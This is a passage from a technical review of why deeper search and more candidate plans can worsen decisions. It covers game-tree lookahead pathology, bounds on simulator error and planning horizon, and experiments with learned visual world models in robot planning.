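The count also becomes more accurate as the end approaches, so the decline occurred even though deeper searches used better evaluations. Nau then changed only how the board is filled, so that positions reached by similar moves had similar strength. In a simulation of 3,200 such games, the share of correct decisions ten moves from the end rose from 88% at depth 1 to 98% at depth 8. Pearl and others have also used this dependence between nearby positions to explain why real games rarely show the effect.

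Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010), in *When is it better not to look ahead?*, combined earlier explanations of why deeper search can lead to worse moves. They found the effect strongest when each position offers many moves, nearby positions have little similarity, and the evaluation can take only a few distinct values. They also found it in parts of real games, including two chess endgames and a modified version of the board game kalah, and concluded that it is more common than researchers had thought.

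Robot plans usually meet the second condition only at certain points. Moving the arm a millimetre further rarely changes the outcome, except at a contact, where it can determine whether the gripper holds or drops the cup.

Monte Carlo tree search averages outcomes instead of taking the maximum, which avoids the upward bias but can hide a good plan among bad ones. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) shows that more search can lead it to worse choices even when every position is evaluated perfectly. The paper uses artificial games in which any move other than one designated winning move loses with a probability called the critical rate.

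Suppose the critical rate is 1, each position has two moves, and it is the program's turn in both a won position and a lost one. Two moves later, 75% of the positions reached from the won position are wins, compared with 50% of those reached from the lost one. After four moves, the shares are 69% and 62.5%. The gap halves with every move, so a search that spreads its effort evenly over the tree loses the ability to tell the two positions apart.

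Their proof requires a search that explores extremely evenly, but in their experiments the effect also appeared with much more ordinary settings. They ran 500 games per setting, with searches of 10 to 100,000 positions. At a critical rate of 1, longer searches eventually made worse decisions under every setting they tried. At 0.5, the effect almost disappeared. Between 40% and 50% of the chess positions they sampled had a critical rate above 0.9. They leave open whether Monte Carlo tree search shows the pathology in real applications.

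A robot with a cup has no opponent, so the most relevant evidence comes from single-agent problems. *Lookahead Pathologies for Single Agent Search* shows that deeper search does not necessarily make choosing the best action more likely in these problems either. *Thinking Too Much* describes this pathology as a practical problem for programs that find paths on maps. Earlier studies reviewed in that paper disagree about what prevents the pathology. One found that estimates prevent it if they never exceed the true distance to the goal and are consistent from one state to the next. Another found that pessimistic estimates, which overestimate the distance, prevent it.

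In *Heuristic Search as Evidential Reasoning*, Hansson and Mayer (1989) studied the eight-puzzle, in which a player slides eight numbered tiles into order. Their baseline program searched to a fixed depth and moved towards the position with the lowest estimated distance to the solution. It seemed to improve with depth, but deeper searches were also more likely to contain one of 17 positions close to the solution for which the estimate is exact. When Hansson and Mayer made those estimates inexact, the program soon stopped improving and ended up little better than random play.

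They then treated the estimates throughout the tree as noisy evidence, much as Smith and Winkler do for a single choice, and combined them with Bayes' rule. This method chose a move towards the solution 70% of the time after searching fewer than seven levels and about 175 positions. The baseline had to search 25 levels and about six million positions to reach the same rate. However, 70% is barely better than chance, because random moves succeed almost 69% of the time in positions that far from the solution.

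### When the simulation stops short of the goal

Deeper search helped in both Pearl's game and the eight-puzzle when it reached positions with exactly known values. Alrasheed and colleagues found a similar benefit for robot planners when the simulation was long enough to reach the target. With an exact simulator and a search depth of five steps, success fell from 92% when the target was five steps away to 41% when it was twenty steps away. At the longer distance, most plans are about equally close to the target after five steps, so the score hardly separates good plans from bad ones.

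They also measured this directly with a learned simulator. At points along successful demonstrations by a scripted expert, they compared the expert's next actions with 100 random action sequences. The table shows, for four tasks with doors and drawers, the average share of random sequences that scored better than the expert's. An uninformative score would give 50%.

| Depth | Target 5 steps away | Target 10 steps away | Target 20 steps away |
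|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5% | 5% | 33% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 0% | 16% |
| 20 | 0.5% | 0% | 0% |

In a drawer-closing task with a target twenty steps away, depth five did worse than chance, scoring 75% of the random sequences above the expert's. A predictor 81 times as large did not extend the distance over which depth five ranked sequences reliably.

The perfect result in the table does not rule out overrating errors, because random sequences are easy to beat and a planner that searches for high scores will find sequences that are harder to beat. When Alrasheed and colleagues replaced the random sequences with slightly altered versions of the expert's actions, 12% to 25% of the altered versions outscored the expert at depth 20, depending on the size of the alteration.

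A stronger test is to let the planner control the arm. Alrasheed and colleagues did this on sixteen simulated tasks, using CEM with three rounds per decision and a picture of the completed task as the target. Each row of the next table covers 320 episodes. In some rows the planner received a new camera image after every step, and in the others it received only the first image and continued from its own predictions.

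| Depth | Plans per round | New images | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | No | 23% |
| 30 | 100 | No | 36% |
| 5 | 100 | Yes | 30% |
| 30 | 17 | Yes | 47% |
| 30 | 100 | Yes | 52% |

The most informative comparison is between the third and fourth rows, where both planners simulate about 1,500 steps per decision. At an error rate of 0.001 per step, each would have a 78% chance of at least one overrating error. The deeper planner still succeeds far more often. For these tasks, simulating as far as the goal helped more than comparing six times as many short plans.

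Deeper search also reduced success on some tasks. Without new images, success at closing a door fell from 85% to 35% when the depth rose from 5 to 30, although the average over all tasks improved. In a separate test with targets twenty steps away, cutting the number of plans to a quarter to allow a depth of 20 lowered success at opening a drawer from 100% to 75%.

Deeper search also helped less with the learned simulator than with an exact one. On the eight tasks in that test, increasing depth from 5 to 20 with the same number of plans raised success from 17% to 37% with the learned simulator and from 4% to 55% with the exact one. Prediction errors may explain part of the difference, but the two planners also used different scores. Alrasheed and colleagues tested no depth above 30, so their results support simulating as far as the goal but provide little evidence about going beyond it.

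Bringing the target closer worked even better than searching deeper. The planner succeeded in 76% of episodes when it had a search depth of five, new images and intermediate targets five steps ahead. The intermediate targets came from an expert's solution of the same episode, which a robot facing a new task would not have.

Short simulations can also improve a policy that already proposes sensible actions. Alrasheed and colleagues further trained π0, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions, on their tasks. At each step, π0 proposed eight action sequences. The simulator predicted five steps of each, and the arm began the one predicted to come closest to the next intermediate target. Success over the sixteen tasks rose from 65% to 77%, and no task got worse. Resampling the tasks gives a 95% interval of 4 to 22 percentage points for the improvement.

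This planner simulates only 40 steps per decision, about as many as the three-action tree has at depth three. With an error rate of 0.001 per step, it would have a 4% chance of an overrating error in each decision, compared with 78% for the CEM planners.

The comparison somewhat favours the simulator, because the policy alone did not receive the expert's intermediate targets. Those targets cannot explain the gain by themselves, since an untrained simulator with the same targets did worse than the policy alone. On the seven tasks where the policy had most room to improve, the learned simulator achieved 82% of the exact simulator's gain, and success peaked at 16 proposals and was no higher with 32.

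The quality of the proposals limits how much selection can help. On four tasks with unfamiliar objects or motions, the policy succeeded in 2.5% of episodes and selection raised this only to 6.2%, because selection can only use actions that the policy proposes.

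## How accurate the simulator has to be, and in what respect

More candidates and deeper simulation help only if the simulator ranks plans well enough. No learned simulator ranks every possible plan correctly, so designers need to know how much error and what kinds of error a planner can tolerate.

### Why some rankings are always wrong

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* compares policies rather than single plans. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Let J(π) be the average total reward that policy π earns in reality, and Ĵ(π) the average total that it earns in the simulator. The simulator is exploitable on a set of policies if the set contains two policies, π and π′, with

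J(π) > J(π′) and Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π)

Both totals use the same reward function, so the definition covers simulator error and leaves scoring error aside.

The main theorem applies to any set that contains some policy and all policies sufficiently close to it. On such a set, a simulator is safe from exploitation only if it ranks all the policies in the same order as reality, or if all the policies have the same value in reality or in the simulator. In general, a simulator can misrank policies without reversing the order of any pair, by rating unequal policies as equal. On these sets, however, a simulator that makes this mistake also reverses the order of some pair, unless it rates all the policies as equal.

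Suppose, for example, that making a slow approach one percentage point more likely adds 2 units of reward in reality but 1 in the simulator, while making a rim grasp one point more likely adds 1 unit in reality but 2 in the simulator. Making a slow approach one point more likely and a rim grasp one point less likely then gains 1 unit in reality but loses 1 in the simulator, so the policies before and after this change form a reversed pair.

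The gradient of a value is the direction in which a small change to the policy raises that value fastest. J and Ĵ rank the policies in the set identically exactly when their gradients point in the same direction at every policy. Wherever the directions differ, some small change to the policy raises one value and lowers the other. Restricting the planner to near-optimal policies, or to policies that almost always take the same action in a given state, doesn't prevent these reversals, because each of these sets still contains some policies along with all their close neighbours.

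The theorem doesn't show how large the reversals are. The two policies in a reversed pair can have almost the same value. For instance, a planner that picks the wrong policy from those within 0.01 of the best loses at most 0.01 in value. The theorem also doesn't show that a planner will find a reversed pair, and a reversal between two poor policies doesn't change which policy the planner chooses.

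A planner that scores N candidates compares a finite set, which the theorem doesn't cover. For finite sets, the paper leaves open when an imperfect simulator can avoid reversals. In its example, every possible simulator ranks three policies correctly. One earns a reward at every step whatever state comes next, one never earns any, and the third always falls in between. Reversals are therefore not inevitable for a planner with a fixed list of plans.

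### The safe horizon

To separate serious reversals from trivial ones, the paper introduces a tolerance ε. It counts only pairs that reality and the simulator rank in opposite orders, each by a margin of more than ε. No such pair can exist if the planner's effective horizon is at most

H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]/2

- The effective horizon is h = 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. A reward t steps ahead counts γ^t times as much as an immediate one, and these weights add up to h. With γ = 0.9, h is 10.
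- ε is the tolerated reversal in units of total reward. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, so ε = 1 is the most that a policy can earn in one step.
- δ is the one-step error. For a given state and action, it is the share of probability that the simulator assigns to the wrong next states. The formula uses the largest such share for any state and action.

With ε = 1, the formula simplifies to H = 1 + 1/√δ. In the last column of the table, the tolerance is a tenth of the highest possible total reward, so it grows with the horizon, which gives H = 1 + 1/(9δ).

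| One-step error δ | H, ε = 0.1 | H, ε = 1 | H, ε = 10% of the highest total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.7 | 11 | 12 |
| 0.001 | 10.6 | 33 | 112 |
| 0.0001 | 32 | 101 | 1,112 |

A longer horizon has more steps at which the prediction can go wrong, and each mistake affects more of the later rewards, so the error in the predicted total reward grows roughly as δh², where δ is the simulator's error per step and h is the number of steps in the horizon. For a fixed tolerance, a horizon ten times as long therefore requires a per-step error about a hundred times smaller. If the tolerance grows in proportion to the horizon, the per-step error needs to be only about ten times smaller.

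The lower rate also applies to the cup example, where value is the chance of success and never exceeds 1, however many steps the task takes. The simulated chance of success after d steps is off by at most 1 − (1 − δ)^d. This bound is just under 10% both for ten steps with δ = 0.01 and for 1,000 steps with δ = 0.0001.

The safe horizon comes from the simulation lemma, a result that Kearns and Singh published in 2002. It limits the difference between a policy's simulated value and its true value. If the simulator knows the rewards exactly, the original limit is δh(h − 1). Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that this is far too high for long horizons, because it lets a further share δ of the probability go wrong at every step, until the wrong share exceeds 100%. They instead follow the share on which simulation and reality still agree, which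 shrinks by a factor of no less than 1 − δ per step. The limit then becomes

|J(π) − Ĵ(π)| ≤ δh(h − 1)/(1 + δ(h − 1))

With δ = 0.01 and h = 11, the original limit is 1.1 and the new one is 1.0. With h = 1,001, the original limit is 10,010, ten times the highest total any policy could earn, while the new one is 910.

No better limit is possible in general. Suppose a robot earns 1 for every second that it holds a cup. A rim grip never slips, and a body grip slips with probability 0.01 each second. The simulator swaps these two probabilities, so its one-step error is 0.01. With an effective horizon of 11, the rim grip is worth 11 in reality and 10 in the simulator, while the body grip is worth 10 in reality and 11 in the simulator. The simulator therefore turns the rim grip's advantage of exactly 1 into a disadvantage of exactly 1, which matches the formula.

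Regret can exceed ε even within the safe horizon. A plan could look slightly better in the simulator than the truly best plan but be much worse in reality, and this doesn't count as a reversal because the simulated margin is too small. Lobel and Parr show that the regret from planning in an inaccurate simulator is at most twice the error in value, so with ε = 1 the limit on regret is 2.

A more serious practical problem is that δ is a maximum. If a simulator is perfect on 9,999 of every 10,000 recorded actions and completely wrong on the remaining one, a handle grasp, its average error is 0.0001, but δ is 1, and the safe horizon for ε = 1 drops from 101 steps to 2. δ is also 1 for a simulator that predicts a single outcome and places the cup a millimetre from where it ends up, because it assigns all the probability to a state that never occurs. The theorem assumes a finite number of states,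 so for robots with cameras it shows how the required accuracy grows with the horizon but doesn't provide a usable depth limit.

### Shorter horizons for poorer simulators

A horizon at which large reversals are impossible isn't necessarily the one that gives the best results. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, looked for the best horizon when the simulator comes from limited data. They distinguish the horizon h that the planner uses from the horizon h_eval that determines how good its results really are. If the data contain n observations of each action in each state, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, then regret is at most

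(h_eval − h) + 2h² · √(log(2·S·A·P/p)/(2n))

except with a small probability p. S is the number of states, A the number of actions, and P the number of policies that could be optimal at horizon h under some set of transition probabilities. The difference h_eval − h is the cost of ignoring distant rewards, and it shrinks as the planner looks further ahead. The rest is the cost of simulator error, which grows at least as fast as h². More data reduce only the cost of simulator error, so the best horizon becomes longer as data accumulate.

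P links this result to the optimizer's curse. A planner that considers only the immediate reward doesn't use the simulator's predictions, so only one policy can be optimal. At long horizons, at least A^(S−2) policies can be optimal. With ten states and two actions, that is at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies. A longer horizon gives the planner more policies to select from and more chances to select an overrated one, which Jiang and colleagues describe as overfitting.

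They tested the prediction on 1,000 randomly generated problems with ten states and two actions. For each problem, they built simulators from 5 to 50 recorded runs of ten steps and judged the resulting plans with a discount factor of 0.99, an effective horizon of 100 steps. In a typical problem, the loss first fell and then rose as the planning horizon increased. The best discount factor for planning averaged no more than about 0.65, an effective horizon of less than three steps. In almost every problem, the best discount factor rose with the amount of data.

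These problems favour short horizons because each action leads at random to one of five states and so has little influence on the distant future. Many robot tasks need longer plans. In the experiments of Alrasheed and colleagues, for example, simulating 30 steps worked better than simulating five.

Jiang and colleagues found the same pattern in a tree search with an exact simulator. The planner used UCT, a form of Monte Carlo tree search, in a benchmark where a rover looks for valuable rocks. An intermediate search depth gave the highest reward whether the planner simulated 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 runs per decision, and the best depth increased with the number of runs. The value estimates were inaccurate because they came from too few runs, so limiting depth can help even when the simulator makes no mistakes.

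Designers can use the data to choose the planning horizon. Jiang and colleagues built one simulator from two-thirds of the recordings and another from the rest, then planned in the first and measured the policy's value in the second. They repeated this for several horizons and kept the one whose policy had the highest measured value. This method performed nearly as well as the best fixed horizon at every amount of data tested.

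Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, call the 2015 bound loose because it ignores the structure of the problem. Their own bound depends on how much the choice of action changes the probabilities of the next states, and on how much the value differs between states. If either measure is close to zero, ignoring distant rewards makes the plan only slightly worse. They find that both measures tend to be smaller for agents that observe only part of the state. This favours short horizons, provided the best policy for the limited view still does well in the full environment.

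### Errors that change the choice

All these bounds count every simulator error, whether or not it affects the choice. Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?*, measured the part of the error that does affect it. They used two latent simulators, LeWorldModel and DINO-WM, on five simulated tasks. For each starting state, they took 128 candidates from the last round of a CEM search and executed all of them in the test environment. They then trained the simulators further with three different recipes and compared how each version ranked those same candidates. They kept the candidates fixed because in an ordinary test a new simulator also leads the search to different candidates, so a higher success rate doesn't show whether the simulator ranks plans better.

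The extra training reduced prediction error in all 18 combinations of simulator, task and recipe, but it significantly improved the choice in only seven of them on the pools that Lu and colleagues used for development.

Each candidate's prediction error is the sum of the pool's average error, which all candidates share, and a remainder specific to that candidate. Squared prediction error counts both parts in full. The planner scores each candidate by the squared distance between its predicted outcome and the goal, so a shared error has the same effect as moving the goal.

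Suppose one plan leaves the cup 1 cm to the right of its target and another leaves it 2 cm to the left. If the simulator predicts both cups 0.3 cm too far to the right, the predicted distances are 1.3 and 1.7 cm, and the planner still chooses the better plan. If it predicts both 1 cm too far to the right, the distances are 2 and 1 cm, and the planner chooses the worse one. An equal error in every predicted position can therefore change the choice if it is large enough relative to the distances to the target, although an equal error in every score never does.

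Lu and colleagues therefore define the decision-relevant error through the costs. Let ĉ_k be the cost of candidate k's predicted outcome and c_k the cost of its real outcome. The planner picks the lowest ĉ_k. Its choice stays the same if one adds a constant b to all predicted costs or multiplies them by a positive number a. The decision-relevant residual (DRR) is the largest error that remains after the best such adjustment:

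DRR = min over a > 0 and b of [max over k of |a·ĉ_k + b − c_k|]

For example, predicted costs of 12, 14 and 16 are far from real costs of 1, 2 and 3, but halving the predictions and subtracting 5 gives the real costs exactly, so the DRR is zero and the ranking is perfect. The real cost of the chosen candidate exceeds the lowest real cost in the pool by at most 2·DRR, by the same proof as for the earlier bound of 2E. If the best candidate beats the next one by more than 2·DRR, the planner is certain to choose it. The bound covers only simulator error, because the real costs come from the same scoring function as the predicted ones, and that function may rank outcomes badly.

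In the experiments, Lu and colleagues measured a typical residual instead of the largest one. This version equals √(1 − r²) when r, the correlation between predicted and real costs within a pool, is positive, so a correlation of 0.9 gives 0.44. It lacks a guarantee comparable to that of the largest-residual version, because a single candidate's residual in a pool of 128 can be up to 11 times the typical one, and a planner is especially likely to choose a candidate that a large error makes look better than it is.

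Even so, the reduction in DRR predicted well which training runs would help. Across the 18 combinations, its rank correlation with the improvement in the choice was 0.82, compared with 0.61 for the reduction in squared prediction error. The predictor that Lu and colleagues had registered in advance, the change in how often the simulator orders two candidates correctly, reached 0.73. Because the 18 combinations come from only six simulator–task pairs, the differences between these three correlations are uncertain.

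Two cases with the same drop in prediction error show the contrast more clearly. In Cube, a robot arm has to move a cube to a goal. The last column gives the share of the gap that training closed between the original choice and the choice based on real outcomes.

| Task and simulator | Squared prediction error | DRR | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T, DINO-WM | −23% | −19% | 57% |
| Cube, LeWorldModel | −23% | −3% | 8% |

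The 8% for Cube is within the margin of error. On the development pools, training changed 80% of the choices for Cube, but only 13% became better and 16% worse. The rest were ties.

Better choices from a pool also didn't guarantee more successful episodes. When the DINO-WM planner controlled the pusher in Push-T, its success rate was 91% before training and 90% after, although the block ended closer to its target after training. Success rates were already near their maximum on most tasks, which left little room to detect an improvement.

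Lu and colleagues also varied the number of candidates in the pools. As they added candidates, choices based on real outcomes kept improving, but the improvement levelled off when choices were based on predicted outcomes. In the normal model of the optimizer's curse, however, a planner with an imperfect simulator obtains the same fraction of the best available value regardless of the number of candidates. The results probably differ from the model because the last round of CEM consists largely of near-ties, and selecting among these adds disappointment but hardly any true value. Averaging the scores of several separately trained simulators reduces the errors they don't share, and Lu and colleagues base a selection rule on this.

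*When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (Min, Li et al., 2026) corrected the shared and candidate-specific parts of the error one at a time. The study used four kinds of simulator on four tasks, with 256 starting states per task and 300 executed candidates per state. The shared part made up most of the squared error in 14 of the 16 combinations. In six of those 14, correcting the candidate-specific part gave a better ranking and a better top 30 than correcting the shared part, even though it left more squared error. Correcting the shared part was not clearly better in any of the 16 combinations, but many comparisons were inconclusive.

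In a separate test with LeWorldModel, correcting the shared part helped more on Push-T and on Reacher, where a jointed arm has to reach a target. Min and colleagues don't know which difference between the tests explains this result. The example with the shifted cups shows that such a result is possible, so designers can't simply ignore shared prediction errors.

The two groups disagree about the source of error on Cube. Min and colleagues found that the distance to the goal picture hardly helped to rank the candidates even when they used real outcomes, which points to scoring error. Lu and colleagues found that in most cases where the planner chose badly, it would have made a near-optimal choice with real outcomes, which points to simulator error. Both findings could be correct, because a score can identify one very good candidate without ranking the others well.

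### Noise in a small artificial world

With a visual simulator, it is rarely clear which parts of a prediction the planner uses. Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, built a world where this is known. An agent on an 8 × 8 grid has to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. Twelve numbers describe the state. Six matter, such as the positions of the agent and the key, and six don't, such as a colour and the position of a moving distractor. They took an exact simulator and added random noise to one group or the other at every simulated step. The planner searched all 256 sequences of four actions.

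| Noise | Total error | Error on numbers that matter | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.020 | 0 | 97% |
| Only on irrelevant numbers | 0.151 | 0 | 97% |
| Mainly on relevant numbers | 0.152 | 0.234 | 37% |

The two noisy simulators differ by less than 1% in total error but by 60 percentage points in success. Across 55 simulators, the rank correlation with success was −0.25 for total error and −0.84 for relevant error. A correlation of −1 would mean that a smaller error always goes with higher success.

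The planner never uses the irrelevant numbers, so noise on them couldn't have done harm. 48 of the 55 simulators differed only in this artificial noise. Among the seven simulators that learned from data, both error measures had a correlation of +0.43 with success, so larger errors tended to go with higher success.

The experiment shows more clearly how much relevant error the planner tolerates. Success stayed at 97% with noise of up to 0.1 grid cells per step, then fell to 85% at 0.2 cells and 46% at 0.3. The planner rounds each predicted position to the nearest cell, which removes small errors, but larger ones put the agent in the wrong cell.

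Wang and colleagues also tested search depths of one, two and four steps. Irrelevant noise did no harm at any depth. Relevant noise that was strong enough to matter did more harm the deeper the planner searched. They attribute this to noise accumulating until the predicted position crosses into another cell. The optimizer's curse may also contribute, because the planner compares 4 sequences at a depth of one step but 256 at four steps, and each sequence has its own random errors.

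This test could show only the disadvantages of depth, because the planner scored the last state of each sequence with its exact value. With an exact simulator, one step was therefore enough to find the best action. Most planners have no such score and need depth to tell good plans from bad ones.

Which errors matter also depends on the task. In a second version of the world, the previously irrelevant colour determined which of two cells was the goal and which was a hazard. With a simulator that had noise on the colour, the success rate dropped from 97% to 82%. With another simulator, which had noise on a number that was irrelevant in both versions, it stayed at 97%, although that simulator's total error was slightly higher. Similarly, the colour of a shelf is irrelevant to a kitchen robot until someone asks it to put the cup on the blue shelf.

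Designers therefore have to know what the task depends on. When Wang and colleagues tried to estimate this from data, their method gave about 40% of the weight to irrelevant numbers, and the resulting measure was no better than total error. Among the 48 artificial simulators, counting just one irrelevant number as relevant weakened the correlation with success from −0.98 to −0.45.

### Why average accuracy says little about selected plans

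Developers usually test a simulator on recordings similar to its training data. A recording shows what followed one action, while a planner has to compare many actions from the same state. Min and colleagues point out that recent motion often reveals which action comes next, and that plausible actions lead to largely the same next state. A simulator can therefore predict recordings well even if it is wrong about how outcomes differ between actions.

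Training on squared error can even make a simulator understate the differences between plans. If the predicted differences have a correlation of 0.5 with the real ones, squared error is smallest when the predicted differences are half as large as the real ones. In an extreme case, Min and colleagues removed the part of LeWorldModel's training that keeps its descriptions of different images apart. The descriptions became nearly identical, which made them easy to predict. Prediction error fell by a factor of about 10,000, but success also fell on every task.

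A simulator can have a low average error and still be badly wrong about rare events. Wang and colleagues trained one simulator on 12,000 random moves, which seldom included picking up the key. Its average error on whether the agent carries the key was 0.070, slightly lower than the 0.080 of a simulator trained on more balanced data. At the moment of pickup, however, it predicted 0.19 when the correct value was 1, and anything below 0.5 counted as not carrying the key. Every simulated path through the door therefore seemed to fail, and the agent never reached the goal. This simulator underrated good plans rather than overrating bad ones, but a low average error can hide either kind of mistake.

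*The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (Singh, 2026) compares four trained versions of LeWorldModel in a world of two rooms connected by a door. One-step error was measured for three of them.

| One-step error | Goals reached, 100 steps away |
|---|---|
| 0.116 | 26% |
| 0.410 | 14% |
| 0.829 | 80% |

Singh describes success as inversely related to accuracy, but this fits the results only partly, since the version with the middle error did worst. In all four versions, success rose with how well the distance between two descriptions reflected the real distance between two positions. Each version was trained only once, so this could be a coincidence, but prediction error would have been a poor guide to the best planner here.

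A scoring function can also be accurate on real images and fail on simulated ones. Singh trained one to estimate how many frames apart two images are. With the accurate simulator, its average error was 12.5 frames on real images and 12.9 on predicted outcomes. With a less accurate simulator, the error was 10.4 frames on real images and 18.0 on predicted outcomes, which is 74% higher. Also training the scoring function on predicted outcomes reduced this difference to 11%.

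Even a representative sample of candidates would be an inefficient test, because the planner doesn't execute a representative candidate. Suppose it compares 1,000 independent candidates, and its designers want at most a 5% chance that it chooses one with an overrating error. In the earlier model with two probabilities, such errors must then affect fewer than about one candidate in 20,000. To establish this with 95% confidence, the designers would have to execute about 58,000 random candidates without finding one error. If they instead executed only plans the planner chose, 59 in a row without an overrating error would be enough. That result would hold only for the situations, depth and number of candidates in the test, because a larger search would select different plans.

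## Experiments with visual world models

A robot's plan can fail because the planner never tried a good plan or because it scored a bad one too highly, and the failure alone doesn't show which. Trying more candidate plans helps if the search missed the good ones, but it can do harm if the simulator overrates bad ones. Jia and colleagues found a way to tell these cases apart and also varied the number of candidates and the accuracy of the simulator separately.

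### Search failures and scoring failures

The method needs tasks with a known solution. Jia and colleagues took 30-step excerpts from recorded demonstrations, started the simulated robot in the first state of each excerpt, and used the excerpt's last image as the goal. The recorded actions therefore solve the task. The planner scores each plan by the distance between its predicted outcome and the goal, so lower scores are better.

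Whenever CEM failed, they also ran the recorded actions through the simulator and compared their predicted cost with the predicted costs of CEM's candidates.

- In a search failure, the known solution costs less than every candidate. The planner would have chosen it if CEM had tried it.
- In a scoring failure, at least one candidate costs no more than the known solution, so the planner could have passed over the solution even if CEM had tried it.

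They applied the test in four simulated environments: Push-T; Wall, where an agent has to pass through the only door in a wall; Metaworld, a set of robot-arm tasks such as opening doors and drawers; and RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen. In Wall, the known solution came from a script. The simulators were DINO-WM, a similar latent model called JEPA-WM, and a version of V-JEPA 2. Both simulators used for RoboCasa had learned from recordings of real robots.

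| Environment | Simulator | Failed tasks | Search failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | DINO-WM | 34 of 96 | 29 |
| Push-T | JEPA-WM | 28 of 96 | 23 |
| Wall | DINO-WM | 25 of 64 | 19 |
| Metaworld | DINO-WM | 67 of 112 | 0 |
| Metaworld | JEPA-WM | 85 of 112 | 0 |
| RoboCasa | DINO-WM | 15 of 90 | 0 |
| RoboCasa | V-JEPA 2 | 10 of 90 | 0 |

The planner thus failed mostly by search in Push-T and Wall, and only by scoring in Metaworld and RoboCasa.

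Jia and colleagues reached the same conclusion in a more laborious check on 64 other Push-T tasks, in which they executed 900 of CEM's 9,000 candidates for each plan. The candidate with the lowest predicted cost succeeded on 44 tasks, and a perfect choice among the 900 would have succeeded on only 47. Better scoring of these candidates could therefore have prevented at most three of the 20 failures. In the other 17, the known solution had a lower predicted cost than all 900.

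Each label describes one failure relative to one known solution. Labeling something a search failure therefore doesn't guarantee that a larger search would succeed, and CEM may have missed some other good plan even in a scoring failure. The mix of failures can also change within the same environment. In Push-T with DINO-WM, 3 of 20 failures were scoring failures when the goal was 30 steps away, compared with 13 of 25 when it was 60 steps away. This increase is consistent with prediction errors that grow with depth, but with JEPA-WM 18 of 19 failures were still search failures.

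### The same cost on real and predicted outcomes

Scoring failures can come from errors in the simulator or in the scoring itself. To separate the two in Metaworld, Jia and colleagues executed several plans per task and recomputed the cost from the image the robot actually reached. A plan succeeded if both the object and the robot's hand ended within 5 cm of their goals.

The AUROC measures how well the cost separated successes from failures. It is the probability that a randomly picked success has a lower cost than a randomly picked failure, so chance gives 0.5. With DINO-WM, the AUROC was 0.94 on real outcomes and 0.54 on predicted ones. The cost itself was sound, but prediction errors left it barely better than chance at identifying successes.

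The next table gives median costs for four kinds of plan. Two of the kinds come from excerpts of other demonstrations in which the hand starts and ends in roughly the right places.

| Executed plan | Predicted cost | Real cost | Tasks solved, of 112 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest predicted cost among CEM's final candidates | 0.32 | 0.63 | 44 |
| Lowest predicted cost among 100 excerpts | 0.41 | 0.30 | 78 |
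| Closest matching excerpt, chosen without the simulator | 0.63 | 0.45 | 72 |
| Known solution | 0.58 | 0.00 | 112 |

The simulator was too optimistic about the plans that CEM had found by searching for low predicted costs, but too pessimistic about the known solution and most of the closest excerpts. In all 68 tasks where CEM's choice failed, its real cost exceeded its predicted cost, by a median factor of 2.3. In one of them, the simulator predicted an open door, but the door stopped about halfway. The optimizer's curse would produce this pattern, but selection may not be the only cause, because CEM's plans also differ more from the training data than the excerpts do.

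Comparing plans within the same task shows the effect of selection more clearly. When one executed plan succeeded and another failed, the real cost ranked them correctly 98% of the time, while the predicted cost did so only 25% of the time, below the 50% expected from chance. The predicted cost did worse than chance because CEM had selected its failing plans for their low predicted costs.

A smaller search didn't remove the problem. On 28 other Metaworld tasks, Jia and colleagues cut the number of candidates per plan from 4,500 to 450. Every failure was still a scoring failure, and the number of solved tasks fell from 13 to 9 with DINO-WM and from 11 to 8 with JEPA-WM.

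### The bound on the extra cost

To explain why some environments produce search failures and others scoring failures, Jia and colleagues use a simple error model. Candidate i has a real cost r_i and a predicted cost r_i + ε_i. Let m be the candidate with the lowest real cost and k the one with the lowest predicted cost. Since r_k + ε_k is at most r_m + ε_m, the extra real cost of the planner's choice satisfies

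r_k − r_m ≤ ε_m − ε_k

The right side is at most the largest error minus the smallest. How large that difference is on average follows from three assumptions.

- The set of N candidates does not depend on the errors.
- The errors average zero and are independent of the real costs. They may depend on each other.
- The errors are sub-Gaussian with scale σ, which means that the average of e^(λε) is at most e^(λ²σ²/2) for every number λ. Normal errors with mean 0 and standard deviation σ meet this condition exactly.

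Let M be the average of the largest error. The exponential of an average is never larger than the average of the exponentials, and the exponential of the largest error is at most the sum of all N exponentials. Therefore, for any positive λ,

e^(λM) ≤ N · e^(λ²σ²/2), so M ≤ (log N)/λ + λσ²/2

The right side is smallest at λ = √(2 log N)/σ, where it equals σ√(2 log N). The same limit applies to the size of the most negative error, so

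average extra cost ≤ 2σ√(2 log N)

The assumptions give a bound half this size. Candidate m has the lowest real cost, and real costs are independent of the errors, so ε_m averages zero and only ε_k contributes.

The bound depends far more on σ than on N. Raising N from 9,000 to 36,000 candidates increases the bound by only 7%, whereas doubling σ doubles it. Errors shared by all candidates cancel out, so σ measures only the error that varies between them. For 30 demonstration excerpts per Metaworld task, that error had a typical spread of 0.19. With σ at 0.19 and 30 candidates, the bound is 0.99, or 0.50 in the halved form. The extra cost measured with DINO-WM was 0.30.

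A second proposition concerns the labels. Suppose the known solution has a real cost of zero and every candidate has a real cost of at least Δ. A scoring failure then requires two errors that differ by at least Δ. If there are |C| candidates, the test reports a search failure with a probability of at least 1 − δ whenever

Δ ≥ σ√(8 log(2(|C| + 1)/δ))

With 9,000 candidates and δ = 0.05, Δ has to be about ten times σ. Most failures should therefore be search failures where errors are small compared with the difference between good and bad plans.

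CEM breaks the first assumption, and Jia and colleagues note that real errors don't average zero and do depend on the action.

### Four times as many candidates

If the error model describes CEM well, a larger search should reduce real costs when prediction errors are small, but mostly reduce predicted costs when the errors are large. Jia and colleagues tested this by raising the number of candidates per round from 300 to 1,200. The table shows median costs for the final candidate with the lowest predicted cost.

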